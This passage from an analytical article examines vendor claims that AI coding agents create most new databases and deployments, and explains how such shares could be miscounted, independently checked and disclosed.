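*Vercel Ship 2026* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, notes that nobody has independently audited these figures. It still predicts that the share will keep rising past half, partly because the number of tokens (pieces of text) that pass through Vercel's AI service each month rose tenfold, from about 2 trillion to 20 trillion. The article calls this a second independent signal, but the share and the token count both come from Vercel, and tokens measure how much apps use language models, regardless of who deployed the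 apps. Vercel reported "more than 50%" in both June and September, so the September figure doesn't help test the prediction.

### People are creating more as well

Supabase's growth figures suggest that agents are not replacing people, even though the share of databases created by agents is rising. Supabase said that database launches had grown by over 600 per cent in a year, which means at least 700 launches for every 100 a year earlier. If AI tools accounted for about 60 per cent of the recent launches, they made 420 of those 700 and everyone else made 280. Even if AI tools had launched nothing the year before, launches without them therefore nearly tripled, from 100 to 280.

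Vercel's figures give a similar result. If weekly deployments doubled from 100 to 200 and agents made 30 per cent of the new total, people made 140. At most 60 of the additional 100 deployments came from agents, and at least 40 came from people. Vercel's statement that agents were "driving the growth" is fair if it means that they contributed more than half, but people's deployments also grew by at least 40 per cent in three months. (Some of those "human" deployments may have come from agents that Vercel didn't recognise, which would make the agents' contribution larger.)

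### A few heavy users

A few customers or tools can account for most of a platform's agent-created share. PingCAP's *TiDB and the Rise of the AI-Native Database* (2026), by its technology chief, Ed Huang, describes one such customer, the agent platform Manus. People can ask Manus for a website or a data analysis, and its agents create and discard databases as they work. Huang writes that agents created more than 90 per cent of new database instances at Manus, that about 99 per cent were used once, and that Manus created close to a million tenants within three months.

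A million in three months is about 11,000 a day. If PingCAP counts each of Manus's tenants as a new cluster in its daily statistics, Manus alone could explain much of the figure for the whole of TiDB Cloud. PingCAP doesn't say whether it counts them this way. The effect could be large. If one of a vendor's 100 customers uses agents to create 9,000 databases, and the other 99 create 10 each by hand, agents create about 90 per cent of the databases for 1 per cent of the customers.

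In an earlier post, PingCAP gave a larger number, 10 million databases, by asking readers to imagine 100,000 users who each run 10 tasks with 10 branches per task. PingCAP then wrote that "this is not hypothetical math" and that Manus worked exactly this way. Huang's later count is about a tenth of that number. The two may be compatible, because the earlier number counts branches and has no time period, but its round inputs make it look more like an illustration than a measurement.

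Vercel said in April that Claude Code accounted for 75 per cent, apparently of the deployments made by agents. If so, Claude Code made more than a fifth of all deployments on Vercel. Lovable and Vercel's own app builder, v0, made up 6 per cent, and Cursor 1.5 per cent. Supabase also named Claude Code as its largest contributor in 2026. Because much of the growth at Supabase and Vercel comes from one product, their two reports are weaker evidence of a general trend than they might seem. If Claude Code began to recommend a different database or host, either company's figures could fall quickly even if people used agents as much as before.

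The summary of Rauch's interview lists a claim that teams using Claude Code deploy five times more often on Vercel. If one team in six used an agent for all its deployments and deployed five times as often as each of the others, agents would account for half of all deployments even though five teams in six never used one. The fivefold difference doesn't show that agents caused the extra deployments, because teams that adopt agents early may have been unusually busy already.

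### How many databases last

A count of creations gives the same weight to a database that runs a salon for ten years and to one that an agent deletes after a minute. Suppose that a platform gains 1,000 databases in a day, of which agents create 800 and people create 200. After a month, 1 per cent of the agents' databases remain, which is roughly what single use on the scale of Manus would leave, and half of the people's. (The second rate is invented.) The agents' share of the survivors is:

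$$\frac{800 \times 0.01}{800 \times 0.01 + 200 \times 0.5} = \frac{8}{108} \approx 7\%$$

So agents created 80 per cent of the databases but only 7 per cent of those that lasted. This result depends heavily on the survival rates. If 12.5 per cent of the agents' databases lasted, agents and people would have 100 each left, and the agents' share would be 50 per cent. If both groups' databases lasted at the same rate, the share would stay at 80 per cent.

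The share changes again if one counts customers, spending or stored data. Suppose that one app builder owns all 800 agent-created databases and 100 separate customers own the other 200. Suppose also that a database that is soon deleted costs one cent, while one that lasts costs $20 in its first month. The agents' surviving databases are mostly prototypes that hold 0.1 GB each, and the surviving databases that people created hold 1 GB each.

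| Measure | Agents | People | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases created | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Databases left after a month | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Customers | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Spending in the first month | $168 | $2,001 | 8% |
| Data stored after a month | 0.8 GB | 100 GB | Under 1% |

The agents' share of stored data would rise to 83 per cent if one of the eight surviving apps became popular and stored 500 GB. Pandis and colleagues argue that neither developers nor agents can predict which small app will suddenly grow. The customer count is also misleading, because the single app builder may have thousands of users. Sacra explains that people who build apps on Lovable can use Supabase without opening a Supabase account, and that Supabase charges Lovable.

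Data on how long agent-created databases last are scarce. Pandis and colleagues say that for about half of the agent-built applications on Lakebase, the "database compute lifetime" is under 10 seconds. This probably refers to the process that answers queries, which shuts down when a database is idle, so the stored data may last much longer. Huang's figure for Manus is closer to a survival rate, although a database that an agent uses once could remain on the system until someone removes it. Huang says that most of the databases disappear within minutes or hours.

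By contrast, the number of databases Supabase manages grew from about 8 million to 50 million in a year, according to Sacra, an average net gain of 3.5 million a month. That is close to the 4 to 5 million it now creates each month, and it presumably created fewer at the start of the year. Either Supabase and its customers delete very few databases, or the two counts include different things. A database can also remain unused, so the total is not evidence of 50 million working apps.

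Supabase's revenue has grown more slowly than its database launches. Asplund estimates that its annualized revenue had risen by about 221 per cent by May 2026, to $170 million, while database launches rose by over 600 per cent. Revenue per launch would then have fallen by more than half. Revenue may partly be lagging behind launches, because a new app usually starts on a free plan and its owner starts paying only once it has grown. Supabase's founders say that nearly all sign-ups through agents get a service running, which is to be expected because the agent sets up the service as part of signing up. They also say that these sign-ups convert to paying customers at a higher rate. That would be good evidence that some agent-created databases have lasting value, if Supabase published the rates.

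### Why vendors count creations

Vendors have a reasonable case for counting creations, even of databases that last a minute, because the control plane has to handle every request to create or delete a database and the system has to keep a record of each one. Huang writes that most of Manus's databases are tiny and that keeping track of them is the real bottleneck, more than storing their contents. Suppose agents create 800 databases a day and each lasts an hour. Only about 33 exist at any moment, but the control plane has to process 1,600 create and delete requests a day, so a vendor that planned only for the 33 could have too little capacity.

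Pricing is another reason. At $5 a month each, Manus's million tenants would cost $5 million a month if Manus kept them all. PingCAP therefore stopped charging Manus for each database and now charges for total usage. On design, Pandis and colleagues similarly argue that a product that costs hundreds of dollars a month even when idle makes no sense for an experiment that runs for seconds.

Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* treats Supabase's numbers as a sign of pressure on capacity, not as proof that each new database has economic value. That seems the right way to use them, since engineers can plan for a million new databases a week, or about 140,000 a day.

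But this argument supports publishing the number of creations more than the agents' share of them. A control plane does the same work for 140,000 requests whether they come from agents or ordinary scripts. A vendor could report an 80 per cent share with 1,000 new databases a day or with a million, but only the million would require a redesign. The share matters more for decisions about sign-up pages, permissions and documentation, which depend on who is making the request.

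Agents can also raise costs without creating any databases. *Databricks sales growth tops 80%, but margin are shrinking* (2026) reports that customers' agents are raising Databricks' costs as well as its sales by cleaning up data and asking questions. A vendor that counted only new databases would miss this work.

### Acquisitions and funding rounds

Vendors have mostly published these figures while selling something or raising money. Databricks first announced in May 2025, in the press release about buying Neon, that agents created over 80 per cent of Neon's databases. Sacra's *Supabase at $70M ARR growing 250% YoY* puts the price at $1 billion, or 40 times Neon's estimated annual revenue of $25 million. A buyer who pays that much has to explain why the company will grow, and agents that create databases day and night are a good explanation. Neon already had more than 18,000 customers, according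 to Sacra, so agents were not the only reason to buy it.

Supabase made its claim when announcing a $500 million funding round. The round valued it at $10.5 billion, up from $5 billion the previous October, according to PYMNTS's *Supabase Raises $500 Million as AI Agents Spark Database Explosion*. In SiliconANGLE's report on the round, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Supabase, calls the company's growth "phenomenal". Rauch gave Vercel's 30 per cent figure at a conference where he also discussed the company's readiness to go public, VKTR reports. Vercel made its claim of a majority in a press release for new products. PingCAP ends its post by inviting readers to try TiDB Cloud and "see why 90% of our new clusters are created by AI agents".

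The figures may still be accurate. Large investors can usually inspect a company's internal data before they invest, and a company that misled them could face legal trouble. Selection is probably the bigger problem. A vendor has little reason to announce that agents create only 5 per cent of the databases on its platform, and one with several possible measures can publish the most impressive. Neon, Supabase, TiDB Cloud and Vercel also offer fast creation and tools for agents, so they attract more of this activity than an older database service would. Averaging their figures would therefore not give a reliable share for the whole industry.

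### The forecast of 99 per cent

In a 2025 CNBC interview described in TMCnet's *Databricks CEO*, Ghodsi said that agents had created about 30 per cent of new databases in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025, and added, "I think it’ll be 99% next year." The first two numbers match Neon's, so he was probably extrapolating from Neon. Later figures can partly test his forecast.

Databricks' next two figures showed no such rise. Neon's share was over 80 per cent in May 2025 and 80 per cent in October. For Lakebase in March 2026, "roughly 4x more" again comes to about 80 per cent. Lakebase's customers may differ from Neon's, and the forecast still had nine months of 2026 in which to come true. Among other vendors, Sacra's figure for Supabase in the autumn was about 70 per cent. PingCAP's "more than 90 percent" is closer to the forecast, but it dates from the beginning of the year and could mean 91 or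 99.

The forecast rise from 80 to 99 per cent is larger than it looks. At 80 per cent, agents create 4 databases for every one that a person creates, and at 99 per cent they create 99. That ratio would have to grow about 25-fold within a year, while the rise from 30 to 80 per cent required only about a ninefold increase. Agents can also create more databases without their share rising. If agents and people both created ten times as many, the share would stay at 80 per cent.

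## How adoption can be checked independently

At the end of 2026, anyone who wants to know whether agents create 99 per cent of new databases will have to ask the companies that sell those databases. Checking their answer means checking whether they counted the databases correctly, whether they correctly labelled which ones were created by agents, and whether the figure holds beyond one platform.

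A figure can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a vendor reports that agents created 800 of its 1,000 new databases. The total may be correct even though an app builder's ordinary code created 300 of the 800. Even if the count and the label are both right, the 80 per cent may apply only to a vendor that tries to attract agents. If that vendor adds a million databases a month, and an older competitor adds four million with agents creating 5 per cent of them, agents create 20 per cent of the two companies' total.

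The number of databases created should be the easiest figure to get right, because the vendor's control plane handles every creation. Telemetry from programs on customers' computers is less dependable. Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks software tests, reproduces a note from May in which a Supabase developer explains a sudden jump in one kind of usage event. Supabase's command-line tool sends the event to link a computer to a user, then saves a file so that it won't send it again. Automated build machines wipe their storage between runs, so the tool sent the event on every run, and the daily total rose from about 15,000 to 638,000. These events aren't a measure of databases created, so the fault isn't evidence against Supabase's published figures, but anyone who had used the events to measure growth would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

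According to the same note, automated build runs accounted for 31 per cent of the events that record a command. Supabase uses those events in six internal analyses, including one with "Agent-Led Growth" in its name. A build can start because a person or an agent changed the code, and the command doesn't show which of them did.

### How vendors recognise an agent

Vendors can use four main signals to label a request as an agent's, and each can go wrong in both directions.

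| Signal | How it works | Agents it can miss | Other requests it can mislabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client name | The program gives its name with each request | An agent that runs an ordinary command-line tool | A script that copies an agent's client name |
| Environment variable | A coding tool leaves a marker for the programs it starts | An agent whose tool sets no marker | A person typing in the coding tool's terminal |
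| Partner account | The vendor counts everything from an app builder's account | An agent working in its user's own account | A database that the app builder's ordinary code creates |
| Tool connection | The request comes through a server built for agents | An agent that runs commands instead | A script that calls the same server |

An environment variable is a named value that a running program passes to any program it starts. If the salon's developer uses Claude Code, Claude Code sets an environment variable called CLAUDECODE. When the agent runs a hosting company's command-line tool, the tool can detect the variable and report that Claude Code ran the command.

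Several companies have published how they detect agents. Vercel offers a free detection package that recognises nine named tools, and the company wants every agent's maker to put the agent's name in a shared variable called AI_AGENT. The package's sample code for usage statistics counts a command as "human" if the package doesn't detect an agent, so anyone who copied that code would count every unrecognised agent and every ordinary script as a person. Vercel doesn't say in the documentation whether its own published share comes from this package.

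The lists also differ between companies. *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, a source file from Aspire, a toolkit for building cloud apps, contains rules for more than 20 agents. It recognises the coding agent Cline by a variable called CLINE_TASK_ID, while a public list from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has CLINE_ACTIVE. If a version of Cline sets only one of these, two companies could label the same command differently. Labels can also differ within one company. In June 2026, according to another note on Coveralls, Supabase fixed a difference between two versions of its command-line tool so that both would count the same things as agents.

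Some detection rules can also count people as agents. The Aspire file treats the variable CURSOR_TRACE_ID as enough to identify Cursor's agent. According to Docs.rs' *is-ai-agent 0.4.0*, the documentation for another detection package, older versions of Cursor need a second signal to distinguish the agent from a person typing in Cursor's terminal. The code in Docs.rs' *detect-coding-agent 0.1.0* makes the same distinction. So a developer who created a database by hand in that terminal could appear in Aspire's statistics as an agent.

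Users can change the result too. A setting in Supabase's tool, described on Coveralls, lets users declare whether an agent is running it. Stripe's *Telemetry* explains that Stripe's command-line tool records a coding agent's name "if detected", but users can switch the reporting off. GitHub offers a similar choice. Some company networks block telemetry. Supabase found this when the blocking made its own tool hang, according to a July note on Coveralls. If large, cautious companies are more likely to block telemetry and less likely to use agents, the remaining data will exaggerate the agents' share.

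The partner account probably leaves the most room for error, because one decision about how to classify an app builder's default databases can relabel thousands of them. Whether they count as agent-created depends on the definition, so the definition has to be public.

### What labelling errors do to a share

The effect of these errors is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the true agent-created share, $t$ the fraction of agents' requests that the vendor detects, and $f$ the fraction of other requests that it wrongly labels as agents'. Then:

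$$\text{observed share} = s \times t + (1 - s) \times f$$

The first part is the agents that the vendor caught, and the second is everyone it mistook for an agent. Someone who knows $t$ and $f$ can work backwards to the true share:

$$s = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a vendor observes 60 per cent and detects 90 per cent of agents' requests. If it mislabels 5 per cent of the others, the true share is 0.55 ÷ 0.85, or 65 per cent. If it mislabels 30 per cent, the true share is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50 per cent. A vendor that misses more agents could have a much higher true share:

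| True share when the vendor observes 60% | 5% of other requests mislabelled | 30% of other requests mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of agents' requests detected | 65% | 50% |
| 70% of agents' requests detected | 85% | 75% |

An observed majority could therefore reflect anything from an even split to a large majority. The errors can also cancel out. With 90 per cent detected and 15 per cent mislabelled, the true share equals the observed 60 per cent, so a correct total doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

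Growth rates are less reliable because the detection rules change. The version history of Vercel's detection package lists additions for Augment, OpenCode, Antigravity, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and v0. Each addition can raise the observed share without any change in what agents do. Suppose a vendor detected 30 per cent of agents' requests in October and 90 per cent in April, and mislabelled no other requests as agents'. If the observed share rose elevenfold, from 2.7 to 30 per cent, the true share would have risen less than fourfold, from 9 to 33 per cent.

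This probably doesn't explain most of Vercel's own rise. Claude Code accounted for three quarters of the agents' deployments in April, and the later additions that name a tool all name other tools. Vercel could settle this by publishing the rules it used on both dates.

### What the public internet reveals

Outsiders can observe some infrastructure directly. When a website gets a certificate, the file that lets browsers confirm its identity, the issuer normally records it in a public log. Anyone can search these logs for new addresses. Domain registries also record each domain's registration date. If the salon's agent bought a domain, the domain would probably appear in both records, with dates, but neither would show that an agent bought it.

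The logs also miss most of what app builders create. Hosts such as Vercel and Railway give each app an address under a domain that all their customers share, and one certificate can cover every address under that domain, so a million new apps might add nothing to the logs. Databases are even harder to count this way, since they don't need a website.

Internet scans give more direct evidence of the resources. Scanning services contact addresses across the internet and record what responds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two such services to look for MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. They searched the services' records for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each candidate MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two of the researchers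 checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

That check measures only the count's false positive rate. Servers behind firewalls or on private networks don't answer a scan, so nobody can tell from the 7,973 how many exist in total.

A second study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), reached a very different count. Padilla combined eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and scanning services, and confirmed 640 servers over four rounds in July 2026, with up to 4,110 candidate addresses per round. The scanning service Censys had listed more than 21,000 by May. Padilla's list of candidates was much shorter than Zhou and colleagues', so the 640 is better treated as a sample than as a total. Still, three counts of the same kind of server within a few months differ by a factor of more than 30.

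Studies that seem to measure the same property may define it differently. Zhou and colleagues found that about 41 per cent of servers required no authentication, while Padilla found that about 92 per cent of the 414 servers tested lacked OAuth. A server that requires a key but doesn't use OAuth counts only in the second figure. About 70 per cent of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' data lacked OAuth, so the different definitions explain part of the gap between the two figures.

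Padilla's most useful result for counting cloud resources is how quickly servers disappeared. Of the 464 confirmed in the third round, 41.6 per cent were gone by the fourth, 72 hours later, though some may have been only temporarily unreachable. A monthly scan would miss many short-lived resources, including nearly all the databases that an agent creates and deletes within an hour. It also couldn't distinguish a person's server from an agent's.

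### Traces in public code

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, catalogues the traces that coding agents leave in public code repositories on GitHub. These can include a file of instructions for the agent (such as CLAUDE.md), a commit that lists the agent as co-author, or a branch whose name begins with the agent's name.

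Different agents leave different traces. In October 2025, the researchers' searches matched about 2.1 million branch names for OpenAI's Codex but only about 3,300 of its settings folders. The researchers list about 42,000 matches for settings folders from Kiro, Amazon's agent, and none for its commits. A study that relied on one kind of trace could therefore rank the tools wrongly. Users can also turn off many of these traces.

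The team applied these methods to 128,018 projects in *Agentic Much?* (2026) and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent showed signs of a coding agent by 21 February. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and put the share at 72 to 76 per cent. When the team measured the older projects again in April, the share was only 26 to 33 per cent.

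The upper estimates come from a correction similar to the error formula. Only 73 per cent of the newer projects with agent files also had commits that the team could identify as an agent's. Robbes and colleagues assumed that they had caught the same fraction of the projects that used agents but had no agent files. They had found 1,510 such projects, so they divided by 0.73 and estimated about 2,060. The assumption may be too optimistic, since people who leave no agent files may also be less likely to leave identifiable commits.

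There were signs that the team had missed much more. The typical commit that appeared to be written by a person added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones. Robbes and colleagues thought it implausible that people had started writing so much more, and suspected that agents had written many of these commits without signing them.

The sample could also exaggerate adoption among new projects. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars from other users. A new project had about seven months to meet these thresholds, which is easier with an agent. One developer had created more of the sampled projects with agent traces than Microsoft had.

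These studies are the best outside evidence for the trend the vendors report. Coding agents spread quickly, and Claude Code was the most common in the newer projects, as it was in Vercel's and Supabase's own figures. But the studies don't confirm any vendor's percentage. They count a project as an adopter even if an agent wrote very little of it. Of the newer projects with agent files, about 27 per cent had no identifiable agent commits, and agent commits made up more than a fifth of the total in fewer than half. Most company code is private, and even a public repository doesn't record what its owner created in a cloud account. The salon's code, for example, might contain a file describing three databases that nobody created.

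### Downloads, customers' logs and surveys

Package download counts are public but easy to misread. Ecosyste.ms' statistics page *@vercel/detect-agent* lists about 3.7 million downloads in one month for Vercel's detection package, six months after its first release. An automated build may download the same package dozens of times a day. A program that checks for agents also has to include the package when a person runs it, so a download doesn't imply that an agent was present.

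Customers' own logs are much better evidence about the customers who keep them. A web agency could list every database in its account, look up which employee or agent created each one, and compare the results with the vendor's labels. If 50 companies did this and published their results, outsiders could estimate how often the labels were wrong. They still couldn't estimate the share of databases created by agents across the whole platform, because the sample might leave out a large app builder that creates more databases than all 50 companies together.

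Databricks reports that agents create 80 per cent of Neon's databases, and in the same document cites a survey finding from MIT Technology Review that only 19 per cent of organisations have deployed AI agents, mostly to a limited extent. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of databases and the second is a share of organisations.

Suppose 100 organisations each create 10 databases by hand, for a total of 1,000. Nineteen of them also use agents, which create another 4,000 databases, or about 210 per organisation. Agents then account for 80 per cent of the 5,000 databases, although 81 of the organisations do not use agents.

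The two figures also describe different groups, since Neon's customers include agent platforms and many small developers whom a survey of large organisations would probably miss. The person answering the survey may not know what the company's programmers use, or may think that "AI agents" means customer-service software. The survey's 19 per cent therefore doesn't refute the 80 per cent, and a higher result wouldn't confirm it. Surveys can help show how widely agents have spread, which a count of databases can't do when a few customers create most of the databases.

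### Checks with access to a vendor's records

An auditor could check the count and the label without making any customer's data public. Under US professional standards, an accounting firm can examine a company's claim and give an opinion on whether it is right, which is one form of attestation. It can also do a cheaper review and report whether it noticed anything wrong, or carry out agreed-upon procedures, which are specific tests whose results it reports without an opinion. Many cloud companies already pay for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines their controls over areas such as security, but that report doesn't cover adoption figures.

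To check a vendor's figure for the share of databases created by agents, the auditor would first recount the databases from the control plane's records. It could then test the labels by creating 100 databases with agents and 100 with scripts or by hand, and checking how the vendor labelled each one. If the vendor labelled 90 of the first group and 5 of the second as agent-created, the best estimates would be $t = 0.9$ for the rate of correct labels on agent-created databases and $f = 0.05$ for the rate at which other databases are mislabelled as agent-created.

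These estimates would be rough. If 5 of 100 test requests were mislabelled, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. An observed share of 60 per cent would then mean a true share between 62 and 66 per cent, and uncertainty about $t$ would add several points in each direction. The range would still be much narrower than without a test. Choosing realistic requests would be harder than making enough of them. A test that used only Claude Code would overstate how many agents the vendor detects, and one that left out an app builder's default databases would probably understate the mislabelling.

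Researchers could do similar work with a sample of records. A random sample of 1,000 creations is enough to estimate a share of 80 per cent to within about 2.5 points. If the vendor removed the names but kept the signals behind each label, researchers could apply their own definition, for example by not counting default databases as created by agents. They couldn't tell from these records whether a developer had approved a command, because that information stays in the coding tool.

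Such access depends on the vendor handing over a fair sample. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it supplied to academics had left out about half of its US users, after an Italian researcher noticed that the data didn't match another of the company's reports. The omission seems to have been a mistake, but it still undermined research that relied on the data. It would be safer for researchers to choose which records they get, using random numbers the vendor can't predict.

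For now, researchers need a vendor's consent to get its data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but a database host isn't an online platform under the Act, and the research has to concern risks such as illegal content or harm to elections.

Securities law puts more pressure on companies, at least those with listed shares. In January 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on the metrics that companies report to investors. The commission expects companies to define each metric clearly, explain how they calculate it and why it is useful to investors, and disclose important changes in method. In April 2022 Twitter corrected its figures, telling investors that it had overstated its daily users by up to 1.9 million for three years because it had counted people with several linked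 accounts more than once.

The guidance applies only to companies that file such reports, which excludes a start-up like Supabase that raises its money privately. Rules against fraud also apply to private share sales. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed its users' purchases. They alleged that contractors did the work by hand and that the real rate of automation was close to zero. That claim was also about whether a person or software performed an action. But a vendor that sincerely counts default databases as agent-created, even if the count is generous, is very unlikely to be committing fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty.

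### What online advertising learned

Advertisers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they pay for audiences that the seller counts. In 2016 Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had counted the total viewing time correctly but divided it only by views that lasted at least three seconds, which inflated the average by leaving out everyone who scrolled past sooner. The following year Facebook agreed to audits by the Media Rating Council, a US industry body that sets standards for audience measurement and accredits services after independent auditors have examined them.

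Audience measurement also has a labelling problem, since programs as well as people load web pages. The industry keeps a shared list of known bots, and accredited services remove those bots' visits from their counts. Because some bots pretend to be people, the Council has separate, stricter requirements for detecting them. Database vendors could fairly easily keep a similar shared list, starting with one like Hugging Face's, and agree on a date for adopting each new version. They would use it to count programs rather than remove them, but they would also have difficulty detecting software that doesn't identify itself.

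Advertisers have a strong reason to insist on audits because they lose money when a count is too high. Neon's customers lack that reason, which weakens the comparison. They pay for storage and computing, and their bills don't depend on whether agents created 60 or 80 per cent of other people's databases. Investors are the closest equivalent to advertisers, but they can ask for private access and have little reason to share what they find.

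### A minimum disclosure

A vendor could make its claim checkable in about half a page. This example uses an invented vendor:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | New databases, excluding branches and replicas |
| Period | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Total created | 1,000,000 |
| Labels | 600,000 agent, 250,000 other, 150,000 unknown |
| Definition of "agent" | A language model decided to create the database; databases that fixed code creates for every project count as "other" |
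| Detection rules | Version 3, in use since July, with a public list of signals |
| Tested errors | 90% of agents' requests detected; 5% of others mislabelled |
| Largest customer | 400,000 of the 600,000 agent-created databases |
| Still in use after 30 days | 60,000 agent-created; 125,000 other |

If the known labels are right, the agents' share is between 60 and 75 per cent, depending on how many of the unknown requests came from agents. The tested error rates suggest about 65 per cent. If the largest customer created only those 400,000 databases, the agents' labelled share without it falls to 200,000 out of 600,000, or 33 per cent. If a competitor published the same table, readers could combine the two companies' figures, which is the only direct way to answer the third question.

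The unit of measurement belongs at the top because it is easily misreported. In June, SiliconANGLE reported that agents accounted for more than half of "all commits" at Vercel, but Vercel's claim was about deployments. The "unknown" row is also important because, without it, a vendor has to attribute every doubtful request to either a person or an agent. Commenting on Supabase's figures, Arkolith asks for some of the same information, including how many databases are active after 7 or 30 days and what share are created by AI, using a definition that doesn't change.

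Vendors would object that some of this is confidential. Total volumes could help competitors estimate their costs, and people in the industry might guess who the largest customer is. The first concern is hard to reconcile with what vendors already publish. Supabase has announced how many databases it creates each week, and Vercel has broken down its agents' deployments by tool. The second concern is more serious, but a vendor could give the customer's share as a range, such as "more than half", and let an auditor see the exact number. Listed US companies must already disclose when one customer provides at least 10 per cent of their revenue, though they don't have to name it.

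Cost is a fair objection to a full audit, particularly for a small company that mentions a percentage in a blog post, but not to most of the table. A vendor that has already calculated a share can easily write down the unit, period, definition and rules it used, and it already has the totals because it divided them to get the share. Testing 200 requests might take an engineer a few days. It seems reasonable to expect this much from any vendor that uses the figure to sell a product, and to also expect an auditor's report from one that uses it to raise $500 million.

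Some vendors may also say that the label is too uncertain to define. Arkolith reports that Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, wrote that exact AI attribution is hard to define, but that databases launched or developed by hand on Supabase are "converging on zero". Attribution is indeed hard to define, because people and agents often share the decisions, but without a definition nobody can measure whether the remainder is approaching zero. A vendor can publish an imperfect definition and, whenever it changes the rules, apply both the old and new ones to the same month. Doing that for one month of Supabase's data would show how much of the rise from over 60 to roughly 70 per cent came from agents and how much, if any, came from a change in the rules.
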